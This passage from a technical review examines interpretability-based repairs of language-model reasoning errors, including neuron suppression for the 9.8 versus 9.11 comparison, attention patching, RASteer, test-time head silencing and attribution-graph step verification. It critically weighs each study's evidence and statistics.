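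A commenter on the lab's launch post, *Introducing Transluce*, described a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no Rs. Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two Rs. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that unrelated meanings of a token can interfere with simple tasks.

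The labels make the explanation sound more certain than it is. A neuron labeled as responding to Bible verses may respond to any two numbers with a punctuation mark between them, in which case suppressing it would interfere with how the model reads numbers in general. A good control would be to suppress the same number of other neurons that are equally active on "9.11". Testing pairs such as 9.8 and 9.85, where the number with more digits is bigger, would also help show whether the change merely made the model prefer shorter numbers, which would be enough to fix its answer for 9.8 and 9.11.

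### Copying attention from a prompt that works

Sandoval first varied the prompt's format. The model always failed in the chat format, which surrounds the question with hidden markers for the user's turn and the model's reply. It also always failed in a question-and-answer format, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" on the next line. It always succeeded when the prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:".

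Because one prompt works and another fails, Sandoval could use activation patching. In the first attempts, Sandoval replaced a whole layer's activations in the failing run with those from the working run, and the model produced gibberish.

Sandoval also tried steering individual neurons, choosing the eight in layers 7 to 15 whose activation at the last token rose most in the failing format. Steering them towards their values in the working run, at strengths from 0 to 10, did not correct the answer. Sandoval concludes that the error involves "irremediable entanglement", meaning that the neurons causing it are also needed for correct comparison. A simpler possibility is that these eight neurons have little to do with the error. Most of them had almost the same activation in both formats, so there was little difference for the steering to add. The write-up of this experiment is also hard to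 follow, since Sandoval calls a difference of 0.064 in one neuron meaningful and 0.113 in another too small to be effective.

The repair that worked copied only the attention part of layer 10:

1. Run the question in the simple format and save what layer 10's attention heads produce.
2. Run it again in a failing format, and replace the attention activations in layer 10 with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual.

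The model now answered 9.8. Sandoval then tried copying fewer heads. Layer 10 has 32 heads, numbered 0 to 31, and Sandoval reports that any eight even-numbered heads were enough, but seven were too few and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. Another test replaced varying amounts of the attention pattern, and the repair succeeded when at least 60 percent was replaced.

It is not entirely clear what Sandoval copied. One passage describes replacing the attention outputs, and another describes replacing the attention weights, which set how much each position draws on each earlier one. Copying the weights would make the model gather its own information from different positions. The repair would be much less interesting if Sandoval copied the outputs, because that would import information from the working run, possibly including its upcoming answer of 9.8.

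The two prompts also don't line up. Sandoval matched positions by counting from the start and stopped patching at the end of the shorter prompt. But the chat format opens with markers that the simple format lacks, so the activation saved at "9.8" would land on a different token. The chat prompt is also longer, so its last few positions, including the one where the answer begins, get no patch. It is surprising that the repair works at all, and hard to see how it could work by restoring the right information at each word. The misalignment might also explain the gibberish from whole-layer patches.

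### How much the repair fixed

Sandoval reports a 100 percent success rate over 1,000 trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 99.7 to 100 percent. But every trial used the same question at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. The output is therefore the same each time, apart from rare hardware effects, and 1,000 trials provide little more information than one. A comparable calculation for one success in one trial gives an interval from about 5 to 100 percent.

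Trying the repair on other numbers is a better test. Sandoval tried five pairs and counts four as successes, but the model had already answered three of those four correctly. The patch repaired one of the two wrong answers, a correction rate of one in two. If the three correct answers stayed correct, the disruption rate was zero in three. Sandoval acknowledges that the method seems limited to numbers with a single digit before the decimal point, and gives 10.9 against 10.11 as a failure.

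The order of the numbers may matter too. All the prompt templates in Sandoval's appendix put 9.8 first, so a patch that made the model choose the first number would look like a perfect repair. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found similar preferences in comparisons between numbers in different notations. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever its value. The best model of that size was right only 70 percent of the time, although probes could read the sizes of numbers from the models' activations. The model may therefore answer correctly in the simple format without comparing the numbers properly, and copying its activations would carry over whatever shortcut it used.

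The appendix makes it less clear which format worked. Its example of a prompt that always succeeds has "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. The format that supposedly always fails is identical except that it has a line break where the example has a space. If both descriptions are accurate, that line break alone determines whether the model answers correctly, and the formats differ much less than the paper suggests. If one is a mistake, readers can't be sure which run supplied the activations for the repair.

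A comparison of six models has a similar problem. Sandoval says each model answered the prompt ten times at temperature 0, which should give error rates at or near 0 or 100 percent. The reported rates include 60, 70 and 80 percent, and five of the twelve rates, including 25 and 95 percent, are impossible with ten runs.

The patch may well have worked every time on the original question, but the evidence covers very few comparisons. The paper was released in August 2025 and does not appear to have been revised or independently replicated since.

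NYU Tandon's publicity article, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, claims more than the paper does. It says the repair improved accuracy by 60 percent without affecting overall performance. In the paper, 60 percent is the share of the attention pattern that had to be replaced. Sandoval reports no test of the model's general performance, so the repair's effect on other tasks is unknown.

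The repair also has little practical use currently, because it needs activations from a run of the simple prompt, which already gives the right answer. Sandoval suggests that using only eight even heads for numerical tasks could cut attention computation by 75 percent, but the experiment replaced activations in eight heads of one layer and left the rest of the model running, including the other heads. It also required a second run to supply the replacements.

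### Why even-numbered heads?

It would be surprising if even and odd heads did different jobs, because a head's number is only a label. The model adds the heads' contributions together, so swapping a neighbouring even and odd head, along with their weights, would not change its answers. There is therefore no obvious reason for training to put number comparison in the even heads. If 16 of the 32 heads became suited to it at random, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones would be about one in 600 million.

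The model's design makes the division between even and odd heads still more surprising. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, then copies the matching "values". *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that heads in Llama-3.1-8B share keys and values in groups of four neighbouring heads, two even and two odd. The even and odd heads in a group can still behave differently because each has its own queries, but they choose from the same stored information.

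The claim that any eight even heads work and any seven fail is also very demanding. Suppose that copying head $i$ moves the model towards 9.8 by an amount $c_i$, that the effects roughly add up, and that the answer changes once the total reaches $T$. Then even the eight weakest heads must reach $T$, while the seven strongest must fall short:

$$\sum_{\text{8 weakest}} c_i \;\ge\; T \;>\; \sum_{\text{7 strongest}} c_i$$

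This is possible only if the 16 heads have nearly equal effects. If seven of them were each 15 percent stronger than the other nine, those seven would have a larger combined effect than eight of the others, and the rule would fail. The limit is approximate because later layers don't simply add the effects, but trained heads usually differ by far more than this. For example, *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer* (Quirke, 2026) found that one head dominated arithmetic in a Qwen model.

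*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which also tested Llama 3.1 8B, gives another reason for caution. It repeated an earlier study of how attention heads handle a prompt that contradicts a known fact. It found the same specialised heads in two older models but much less specialisation in the Llama model. That task was different from comparing numbers, so the result does not rule out specialised heads for number comparison.

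It is unclear how many combinations of heads Sandoval tested. The appendix describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, with 50 trials each. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16, so testing combinations of eight alone would take 643,500 runs. Sandoval reports "more than 3,000" trials in total and four to five hours of computing. Finishing 643,500 runs in five hours would require about 36 complete answers a second, which is far too fast for this model when it handles one prompt at a time. The experiment probably covered a small sample of combinations, which would make the claim about "any eight" heads an extrapolation.

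The paper is also inconsistent about how much must be copied. Sandoval writes that eight of the 32 heads are enough, but also that a repair succeeds only when it targets a complete attention module, and that interventions on individual heads are too narrow. "Individual heads" may mean one head at a time, but eight of the 32 heads are still not a complete module.

For comparison, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) looked for attention heads responsible for sign errors in mathematics and checked its results on problems not used in the search. Switching off all the attention in one suspect layer of a Qwen model corrected none of the 44 cases used in the search and none of the 147 others. This negative result rests on many different problems, while Sandoval's result rests mainly on one. With so many layers and combinations of heads to try, a patch can change one answer by luck.

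A mistake in the code could also produce a pattern of evens and odds. After the attention heads finish, a matrix mixes their results into a list of 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. If a program cut that list into 32 pieces and treated each piece as a head, the "even heads" would be alternating blocks of mixed output. There is no evidence that this happened here, but a replication should check for it early. It should also test early on whether random sets of eight heads, with evens and odds together, work as well as sets of eight even heads.

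Sandoval also used SAEs to explain why layer 10 matters. Of the 20 most active features in each format, the two formats shared only two at layer 7 but 16 at layer 10. Sandoval's explanation is that the model first represents the formats separately, then recombines the information with different strengths. But the overlap was just as high at layer 31. The main examples of changed strengths come from layer 13, after the repair. One is feature 25523, which Sandoval describes as numerical and which was about 1.5 times as strong in the failing format. A layer 10 feature with the same number is listed as a detector for question-and-answer formatting, but each layer has its own dictionary, so the shared number doesn't mean they are the same feature.

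### Can both explanations be true?

The two findings can be reconciled, at least in outline. The September 11 and Bible neurons might push the model towards 9.11 in every format, while attention at layer 10 determines whether it gives that answer. In the simple format, for instance, attention might pass along stronger evidence that the numbers are ordinary decimals. Turning down the neurons would then weaken the push towards 9.11, while copying the attention would strengthen the evidence for 9.8.

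Some of Sandoval's measurements are consistent with this. Using Monitor's code, Sandoval recorded ten neurons that respond to "9.11" and found that their activations differed little between the simple and chat formats. The most active neuron measured 1.68 in the simple format and 1.80 in the chat format. If these ten include the neurons Transluce blamed, those neurons are active whether or not the model makes the error, and something else must explain why the format matters. But the online version of Monitor supports only the question-and-answer format, so the two teams may not have studied exactly the same failure.

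Researchers could test the connection directly by applying the layer 10 repair to a failing prompt and measuring the September 11 and Bible neurons from layer 10 upwards. (The repair can't affect neurons in earlier layers while the model reads the prompt.) If the neurons became less active, the researchers would restore their original values while leaving the repair in place. If the model then answered 9.11 again, the repair would depend on reducing those neurons' activity, whereas an answer of 9.8 would mean it works some other way.

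A second experiment should test what the copied attention contains, given Quirke's results. In three models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Quirke identified attention heads that seemed responsible for tasks such as arithmetic and number comparison. Switching these heads off impaired performance on the task, and restoring their activations in the same prompt often repaired it. But copying their activations into a different prompt did not reliably make the model perform the first prompt's task. Quirke recommends a same-answer control, in which the source prompt has the same answer but requires a different computation.

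The control could be a prompt that asks the model to repeat the number 9.8. If copying the layer 10 attention from that prompt also fixed the comparison, the original repair would probably be supplying the answer, or a general preference for it. The opposite test would copy attention from a correct comparison of two other numbers, such as 7.6 and 7.25. If this made the model choose 9.8 over 9.11, and also worked with the numbers in either order and on pairs where the longer number is bigger, then layer 10's attention would contain information about how to compare decimals. The repair could then fix questions whose answers nobody had worked out beforehand.

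## Bracket matching and long chains of steps

Transluce attributed the 9.8 error to neurons for dates and Bible verses, which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Two studies treat this kind of interference as a common cause of mistakes and test the idea on far more prompts. In both, some components promote the right answer while others promote a wrong one, and the model errs when the second group has more influence. One repair strengthens the good components, and the other switches off a bad one.

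### Counting closing brackets

The line of code `print(str(str(819` needs three closing brackets. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on lines like this, each with one to four open brackets. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, to three models with about 7 billion. The models' vocabularies contain a single token for each of ")", "))", ")))" and "))))", so a model has to get the whole count right in one prediction.

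All seven models handled one and two brackets almost perfectly. Most did worse with four, and every GPT-2 model failed every time.

To see which components favoured the right token, Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens separately to what each attention head and neuron adds at the last position. This shows how high each component scores every token. They used these scores in two ways, on 350 training prompts for each number of brackets:

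- **Accuracy.** A component is right on a prompt if it scores the correct token at least as high as the other three bracket tokens. Rai and colleagues say that a component implements a "sound mechanism" if it is right at least 70 percent of the time for more than one number of brackets.
- **Promotion.** A component promotes a token if it gives that token at least half of its highest score for any token. Recall is how often a component promotes a token when that token is correct, and precision is how often the token is correct when the component promotes it. The F1 score combines the two.

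In CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, only head 0 in layer 30 passed the accuracy test for all four numbers of brackets, out of 1,024 heads. It was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96 percent. The same head in Llama 2 passed for two and three brackets. Since one head in CodeLlama could solve the task better than the whole model did, there is good evidence of a reasoning error rather than a missing skill.

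No component had high precision. Most promoted several bracket tokens at once, and the model reached the right answer only by adding many of these contributions together. Each neuron adds or subtracts one fixed pattern of scores. For example, neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama raises both ")))" and "))))" when it is positive and ")" when it is negative, so it can help separate one bracket from four but can't do much to separate three from four.

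Passing the accuracy test for a single number of brackets means very little, because a head that always favors "))))" is right on every four-bracket prompt and wrong on all the others. GPT-2 XL had more than a dozen heads that passed the test for four brackets, yet the model never got a four-bracket prompt right.

### Scaling up the reliable heads

RASteer, the repair that Rai and colleagues built on this analysis, works as follows:

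1. Rank the components by how many of the four bracket counts they pass for.
2. Within each group, rank them by average F1 score.
3. Multiply the output of the top few by a number $\alpha$, at every position in the text.
4. Try values of $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 2.0 on 150 further prompts per bracket count, keep the best one for each model, and test it on another 150.

The same heads and the same $\alpha$ apply to every prompt, so nobody has to know in advance how many brackets a line needs.

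| Model | Three brackets, before | Four brackets, before | Heads scaled up to reach about 100% on four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | not reached with 60 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | about 10 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 10 or fewer |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 10 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% | 5 |

Every model reached about 100 percent accuracy for every number of brackets, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets, so the repair spoiled almost no right answers on this task. Scaling neurons worked much less well. In GPT-2 XL, sixty neurons had no effect on three-bracket prompts, while five heads raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. The poor results with neurons may be specific to this task, since other researchers have improved scores on mathematics benchmarks by steering neurons.

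To check for side effects, Rai and colleagues scaled the top 20 heads in the three largest models and ran HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. On net, CodeLlama solved one fewer problem (30.48 to 29.87 percent), Pythia solved one more (10.36 to 10.97 percent) and Llama 2 solved nine more (11.58 to 17.07 percent). When they scaled as many as 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

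The gains on arithmetic were smaller. Each problem had two numbers and one operation. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads again, this time by recall, and scaled the top 30. Pythia improved the most, from 14.41 to 34.66 percent on multiplication and from 19.91 to 34.75 percent on division. Llama 3 8B started between 74 and 88 percent and gained between 0.1 and 6 points, depending on the operation. GPT-2 XL improved only on division, by 4 points. RASteer may be able to raise a score from 0 to 100 percent only when the model consistently makes one particular mistake.

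### Did the sound heads win?

In the bracket tests, prompts with the same number of brackets differ only in a three-digit number, so 150 test prompts are closer to one prompt with small variations than to 150 different problems. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

Most of the heads they scaled up were also not sound by their own definition. Llama 2 has only two heads that pass for more than one number of brackets, but correcting its errors took ten. At least eight of those ten passed for one number at most, and some may promote "))))" whatever the prompt. Scaling them up would add a roughly fixed bonus to that token. If the model already favoured the correct answer by a wide margin for one, two and three brackets, the bonus could correct the four-bracket prompts without spoiling the rest. The correction would then not require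 a sound mechanism to overcome a faulty one.

Adding a constant to the score for "))))" would test this directly. Rai and colleagues report neither that test nor one with randomly chosen heads. They do compare RASteer with scaling the heads that matter most according to activation patching, which worked about as well in models with more than a billion weights. In Pythia, each of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100 percent. They see this as a sign that the model has more sound mechanisms than it needs, but it could also mean that many different interventions can correct the same error.

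In smaller models, the choice of heads mattered more. Scaling ten RASteer heads in GPT-2 Medium gave about 100 percent accuracy on the four-bracket task. When Rai and colleagues also scaled five heads identified by activation patching as important at earlier positions in the prompt, accuracy fell to 4 percent. Those heads prepare information for later layers, which may process it badly when scaling changes its strength.

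The result for GPT-2 Small is harder to explain. The model has as many heads that are accurate on four brackets as GPT-2 Medium, and their F1 scores are similar. If the balance between sound and faulty heads determined the outcome, the same repair should have worked on both. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to an "unexplored factor".

### Losing the place in a long problem

A bracket error happens in a single prediction, but written reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens and go wrong at any of them. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) found that models consistently failed on longer shortest-path problems, and that more computation at inference time did not fix this.

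In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside four models. Some of them also worked on CREME, the weight edit for two-step questions. For this study, they used seven tasks that they could lengthen without requiring any new skill. In one, a coin starts heads up, and up to 50 named people each flip it or leave it alone. The model has to write out every step and say which side faces up at the end. The other tasks were multiplying long numbers, adding and subtracting long lists of numbers, joining the last letters of words, counting objects, and tracing two short programs.

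For each task, Li and colleagues listed five to nine kinds of mistake and recorded where the first one occurred. A key error type is one that makes up at least 30 percent of errors. In the 50-step coin problem, 78.6 percent of the errors by Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, came from naming the wrong person at the start of a step. In multiplication, 96.3 percent came from picking the wrong digit or shifting a result by the wrong number of places. As problems got longer, these errors increased while the others stayed fairly stable.

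Many of the key errors occur when the model finds or copies the next item, rather than when it works out what follows from it. Llama 3 8B often tracked the coin correctly through every step but then copied the final state wrongly, which accounted for 72.4 percent of its errors on that task. This helps repair because researchers can study a few token positions instead of the whole solution.

### Heads that favour the wrong continuation

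Li and colleagues took ten right and ten wrong predictions at one of these positions and separated the attention heads into groups. Answer-writing heads, mostly in the later layers, put the next token into the residual stream. The researchers identified them by removing each head's output and measuring how far the token's logit-lens probability fell. In the coin problem, six of the ten strongest answer-writing heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. When Qwen2.5 was about to write the wrong name, two of these heads still ranked the right name highly, at 4.33 on average against 2.47 for the wrong one.

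The difference arose earlier, in what Li and colleagues call processing heads. They silenced each of the model's 784 heads in turn by setting its output to zero at every position. Apart from the heads needed for any sensible prediction, those that supported right predictions hardly overlapped with those that supported wrong ones. Silencing any one of a few "erroneous processing heads" raised the right token's average probability by about 60 percentage points.

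They then tried this on 100 other wrong predictions and 300 right ones for both the coin problem and multiplication. It corrected many of the wrong predictions and left most of the right ones unchanged. After a correction, 14 of the 15 heads that mattered most were the same as in ordinary right predictions. This suggests that silencing the head restored the model's normal way of getting the answer.

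The location of these heads complicates this explanation. Across tasks, Li and colleagues chose eight heads to silence in Qwen2.5, five of them in the first layer. A first-layer head can read only the tokens themselves, before the model has processed them, so it can hardly contain a wrong line of reasoning. Silencing it changes the information every later layer receives, which may remove the cause of the error or might just happen to shift a close decision towards the right token.

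### Silencing heads during a run

The repair, called test-time correction of reasoning (TCR), has to decide when to act and which head to silence:

1. At each new token, measure the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all the probability on one token, and higher when it spreads the probability out.
2. If the entropy is at most 0.3, keep the token and move on.
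3. If it is higher, pass the text so far to a small second model, which ranks eight to ten candidate heads by how likely silencing each one is to help.
4. Silence each of the top three separately, and use the token that most of the three runs choose.

The second model has half a billion weights. Li and colleagues collected errors from about 20,000 problems in each of five of the tasks, tested which heads corrected each error, and then trained the model on the results. The table gives accuracy before and after TCR on 100 problems per task, averaged over three runs. Li and colleagues did not use the last two tasks to choose the heads or train the second model.

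| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-3 mini | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 48.3 → 60.4% | 51.2 → 55.8% | 70.0 → 82.0% | 98.7 → 100% |
| Multiplication | 43.0 → 48.2% | 8.1 → 11.5% | 0 → 0% | 24.7 → 29.3% |
| Joining last letters | 11.7 → 16.2% | 53.1 → 56.1% | 81.0 → 82.3% | 67.5 → 68.0% |
| Program tracking folders | 56.8 → 66.6% | 9.2 → 11.2% | 15.2 → 28.2% | 96.9 → 97.0% |
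| Adding and subtracting | 39.2 → 46.0% | 1.0 → 4.0% | 22.9 → 39.4% | 92.7 → 93.6% |
| Counting objects (new) | 52.0 → 56.0% | 30.9 → 45.0% | 68.8 → 67.8% | 85.0 → 88.1% |
| Program counting students (new) | 41.1 → 46.0% | 72.0 → 76.0% | 4.5 → 7.8% | 98.0 → 99.0% |
| Average | 41.7 → 48.5% | 32.2 → 37.1% | 37.5 → 43.9% | 80.5 → 82.1% |

Many of the individual gains are small enough to be noise with 100 problems, but 26 of the 28 results went up and one went down. Li and colleagues do not report how many answers TCR corrected and how many it spoiled. For Qwen2.5, errors fell by a net 12 percent or so.

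They also tested a version that knew exactly where each error would occur. Qwen2.5's average rose to 61.3 percent, so better detection would help a lot. Even then, about two thirds of the problems it originally got wrong would remain wrong, and Llama 3 still got every multiplication problem wrong.

The entropy threshold explains part of the gap. Wrong predictions in the coin problem had higher entropy than right ones, but in Qwen2.5 they still averaged only 0.097. Since entropy is never negative, at most 32 percent of them could have reached the threshold of 0.3. The model was therefore too confident in at least two thirds of these errors for TCR to correct them.

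Several comparisons suggest that the choice of head matters. Banning the model's first choice of token and sampling again barely helped on coin flips and made results much worse on multiplication and one of the programs. Picking randomly among the candidate heads did worse than using the trained second model. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on the right tokens at the same error positions, which raised its average to only 43.9 percent.

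TCR also raised the average score of a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, from 60.1 to 64.5 percent. A simpler version of TCR raised the score of a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, trained to produce long written reasoning, from 43.6 to 47.6 percent on three tasks and shortened its answers by 13.6 percent.

### One faulty head against three sound ones

An invented example shows how the two repairs differ. Suppose a line of code needs four closing brackets, and the model must choose between "))))" and ")))". Three working heads each add 1 to the correct token's lead over the wrong one, and a faulty head subtracts 4. With only two options, a lead of $m$ gives the correct token a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

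| | Sound heads | Faulty head | Lead of right token | Probability of right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3 × 1 | −4 | −1 | 27% |
| RASteer with α = 1.5 | 3 × 1.5 | −4 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Faulty head silenced | 3 × 1 | 0 | +3 | 95% |

RASteer works here with any $\alpha$ above 1.33. TCR would act too, because the entropy of the original prediction is about 0.58.

If the faulty head subtracted 6 instead of 4, both RASteer and TCR would fail. RASteer's largest allowed multiplier, 2.0, would only produce a tie. Silencing the head would still give the right answer, but TCR would not silence it, because the model would put 95 percent of the probability on the wrong token and the entropy would be only 0.19.

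The low-entropy rule also protects right answers. Suppose a line needs three brackets, and the "faulty" head correctly favours ")))" by 4, one sound head wrongly favours "))))" by 1, and the other two add nothing. The right token leads by 3. RASteer with $\alpha$ = 1.5 would reduce the lead to 2.5, so the answer would stay right. Silencing the strong head would change the lead to −1 and make the answer wrong. TCR would not intervene, because the entropy is again 0.19.

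The contributions of real heads don't add up this simply. The heads that TCR silences act mostly through later heads, so removing one also changes what the others contribute, and other components may compensate for its removal.

### What each repair needs to know

Neither repair needs the answer to the question at hand, an advantage over memory injection and CREME, but both need labelled examples beforehand. RASteer takes 350 training prompts per bracket count, each with a single correct token and a short list of alternatives. This format suits brackets and short sums, but it would be hard to apply to a long solution with many acceptable wordings. RASteer needs nothing further once someone has chosen the heads and the multiplier.

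TCR needs far more preparation. Someone has to find the typical errors in each task, collect thousands of them, test the candidate heads on each one and train the second model. Li and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompts so the models would follow a standard solution format, which made errors easier to locate. During a run, TCR has to detect errors reliably and then make a change that helps. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on number puzzles and could predict from its activations whether it would succeed, but steering along the directions they found did not consistently improve its answers.

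### Do the same heads work elsewhere?

Rai and colleagues ranked heads using all four bracket counts together, so they did not test whether heads chosen on short lines also repair longer ones. They made a new ranking for arithmetic. On HumanEval, scaling the bracket heads did little harm to other coding performance, and it may have helped Llama 2.

TCR has better evidence of generality. On the two new tasks, accuracy rose in seven of eight cases. The largest gain was Phi-3's 14.1 points on counting objects, and the only loss was Llama 3's on the same task. On Big-GSM, a set of long word problems closer to ordinary mathematics, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.4 for Phi-3. Phi-3's gain is about as large as the reported margin of error. TCR also helped Qwen2.5 across a range of lengths on four tasks, including coin problems with 10 to 50 steps. Li and colleagues don't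 say how long the second model's training problems were, so it is unclear whether the tests included lengths it wasn't trained on.

Despite this transfer, a head that can be silenced to correct errors in one task may be essential in another. Two of the eight heads that TCR may silence in Qwen2.5 are among those that Li and colleagues found essential in the coin problem. Silencing either one left almost no probability on the model's original answer, right or wrong. One of the two, head 11 in layer 3, is also the head they silenced to correct digit errors in multiplication. TCR can still work because it chooses a head for each context, but always silencing head 11 would ruin the model's performance on the coin problem.

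In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on context in four Llama 3 models. They scaled each head's output with a gate between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to make the right answers more likely without changing the model's weights. A head counted as interfering if its gate closed even when the training favoured keeping gates open. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting points. On mathematics problems in the 8-billion-weight model, 21.2 percent of heads interfered in at least one run, but only 1 percent in all ten. Whether a head did harm seemed to depend on which other heads were active.

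Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, used a version of this method to silence the same heads on every question. They used fewer than 50 labelled examples to choose about six to eight heads, some because they supported confident wrong answers and others because they did not support confident right ones. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, silencing these heads made the three models less sure of their wrong answers, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but the accuracy itself stayed about the same.

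## An arithmetic error traced through the model's computation

Test-time correction acted only when the model's next-token prediction was uncertain, so it missed errors made with high confidence. Catching those errors requires some other sign that a step has gone wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the pattern of internal activity behind each written step. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), mainly detects errors, but in two cases they also used it to choose a feature to change, after which the model reached the right answer.

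They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model that compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly. The test problems were arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, true-or-false logic expressions (the Boolean task), and school-level word problems from GSM8K, a widely used dataset.

### From a written step to a graph

CRV has four stages:

1. Replace each of the model's 32 MLP layers with a transcoder.
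2. For each step the model writes, build an attribution graph of the computation.
3. Reduce the graph to a fixed list of measurements.
4. Train a classifier to tell from these measurements whether the step is wrong.

Each transcoder has 131,072 features, and at most 128 of them are active at any one token. The nodes of each attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. Each arrow between nodes has a weight that gives the strength of one node's influence on the other. For two features at the same position, the direct influence of the earlier feature $i$ on the later feature $j$ is

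$$w_{i \to j} = a_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_i$ is the pattern it adds to the residual stream, and $e_j$ is the pattern the later feature responds to. Attention heads carry influence between positions in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues then discard the weakest nodes and arrows, keeping those that account for about 80 percent of the total influence on the output.

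*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses the same term for a coarser graph, in which each node is a whole token position at one layer. The finer graph is more useful for repair because a researcher can turn a single feature up or down.

Even the finer graph is incomplete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can show what a head copied but not why it copied from that position. This matters for arithmetic because a model may go wrong by attending to the wrong number. The graphs also contain "error nodes", which stand for the parts of the computation that the transcoders failed to reproduce.

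The measurements include how many features are active, how strong they are, how they spread across the layers, how densely the graph is connected, and how long the path is from the question to the predicted token. They also include two standard measures of uncertainty, the probability of the top token and the entropy. The classifier combines many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

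Zhao and colleagues build the graph at the last token of a step, after the model has written it. The graph therefore traces the model's prediction of what comes after the step, not its calculation of the incorrect number. They also tried building the graph one step earlier, before the model had begun the step. This worked less well on arithmetic and logic and about equally well on word problems. The better-performing version can flag an error only after the model has written it, so any repair has to generate the step again.

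### How well the graph predicts a wrong step

To train the classifier, Zhao and colleagues used a larger Llama model to label each step as correct or incorrect. For arithmetic and logic, they also had the original model restate the simplified expression after each step, and a program checked whether its value had changed. If the model turns (3+5)*2 into 8*2, the value is still 16 and the step passes. They kept a label only when it matched the program's result, and discarded everything after the first wrong step.

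The main measure is AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen incorrect step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect ranking gives 100. The table also gives the share of correct steps that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the incorrect ones.

| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best other method | Right steps flagged, CRV | Right steps flagged, best other method |
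|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% | 63% |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% | 88% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% | 86% |

CRV ranked steps better than every alternative on all three tasks, with a large lead on arithmetic. But the methods with the second-best AUROC were simple scores computed from the model's output, which need no training, while CRV learned from labelled steps. Zhao and colleagues also trained two probes on the model's activations, but these did little better than guessing. For logic and word problems, the best layer they found for the probes was layer 0, where the model has not yet computed anything, so the probes may have been weak. The logic result is also less certain than the others because its test set contained only about 50 wrong steps.

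Wrong steps are so rare that even a good ranking produces many false alarms. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. At the threshold in the table, CRV would catch 114 of them but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3 percent of the flagged steps would be wrong. Out of 10,000 GSM8K steps, it would catch about 630 wrong ones and flag more than 7,400 correct ones, so 8 percent of the flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 6.6 percent of all steps.

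This limits what an automatic repair could achieve. Suppose a program altered the model whenever CRV flagged an arithmetic step, and this corrected all 114 real errors. It would still do more harm than good if it spoiled more than about 3 percent of the correct steps it affected. A stricter threshold would produce far fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

The connections in the graph contributed the least to CRV's performance. Leaving out measurements of the connections lowered the AUROC on arithmetic only from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out the strength and influence of the features lowered it to 88.3. Much of the signal therefore comes from which layers are active and how strongly, and measuring that doesn't require working out how the features affect one another.

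A classifier trained on one task transfers poorly to the others. CRV scored 57.0 on GSM8K when trained on arithmetic, below the 62.6 of the best untrained method, and 44.4 when trained on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance. The combined classifier scored 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on GSM8K, marginally better than training on GSM8K alone, but its 65.2 on logic was about 11 points below the classifier trained only on logic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns, so a new task would need its own labelled errors.

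### Setting a multiplication feature to zero

The first repair concerns the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), which equals 7 × 21, or 147. The model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by the outer 7 before adding the 7 inside the brackets. This gave 98 + 7 = 105.

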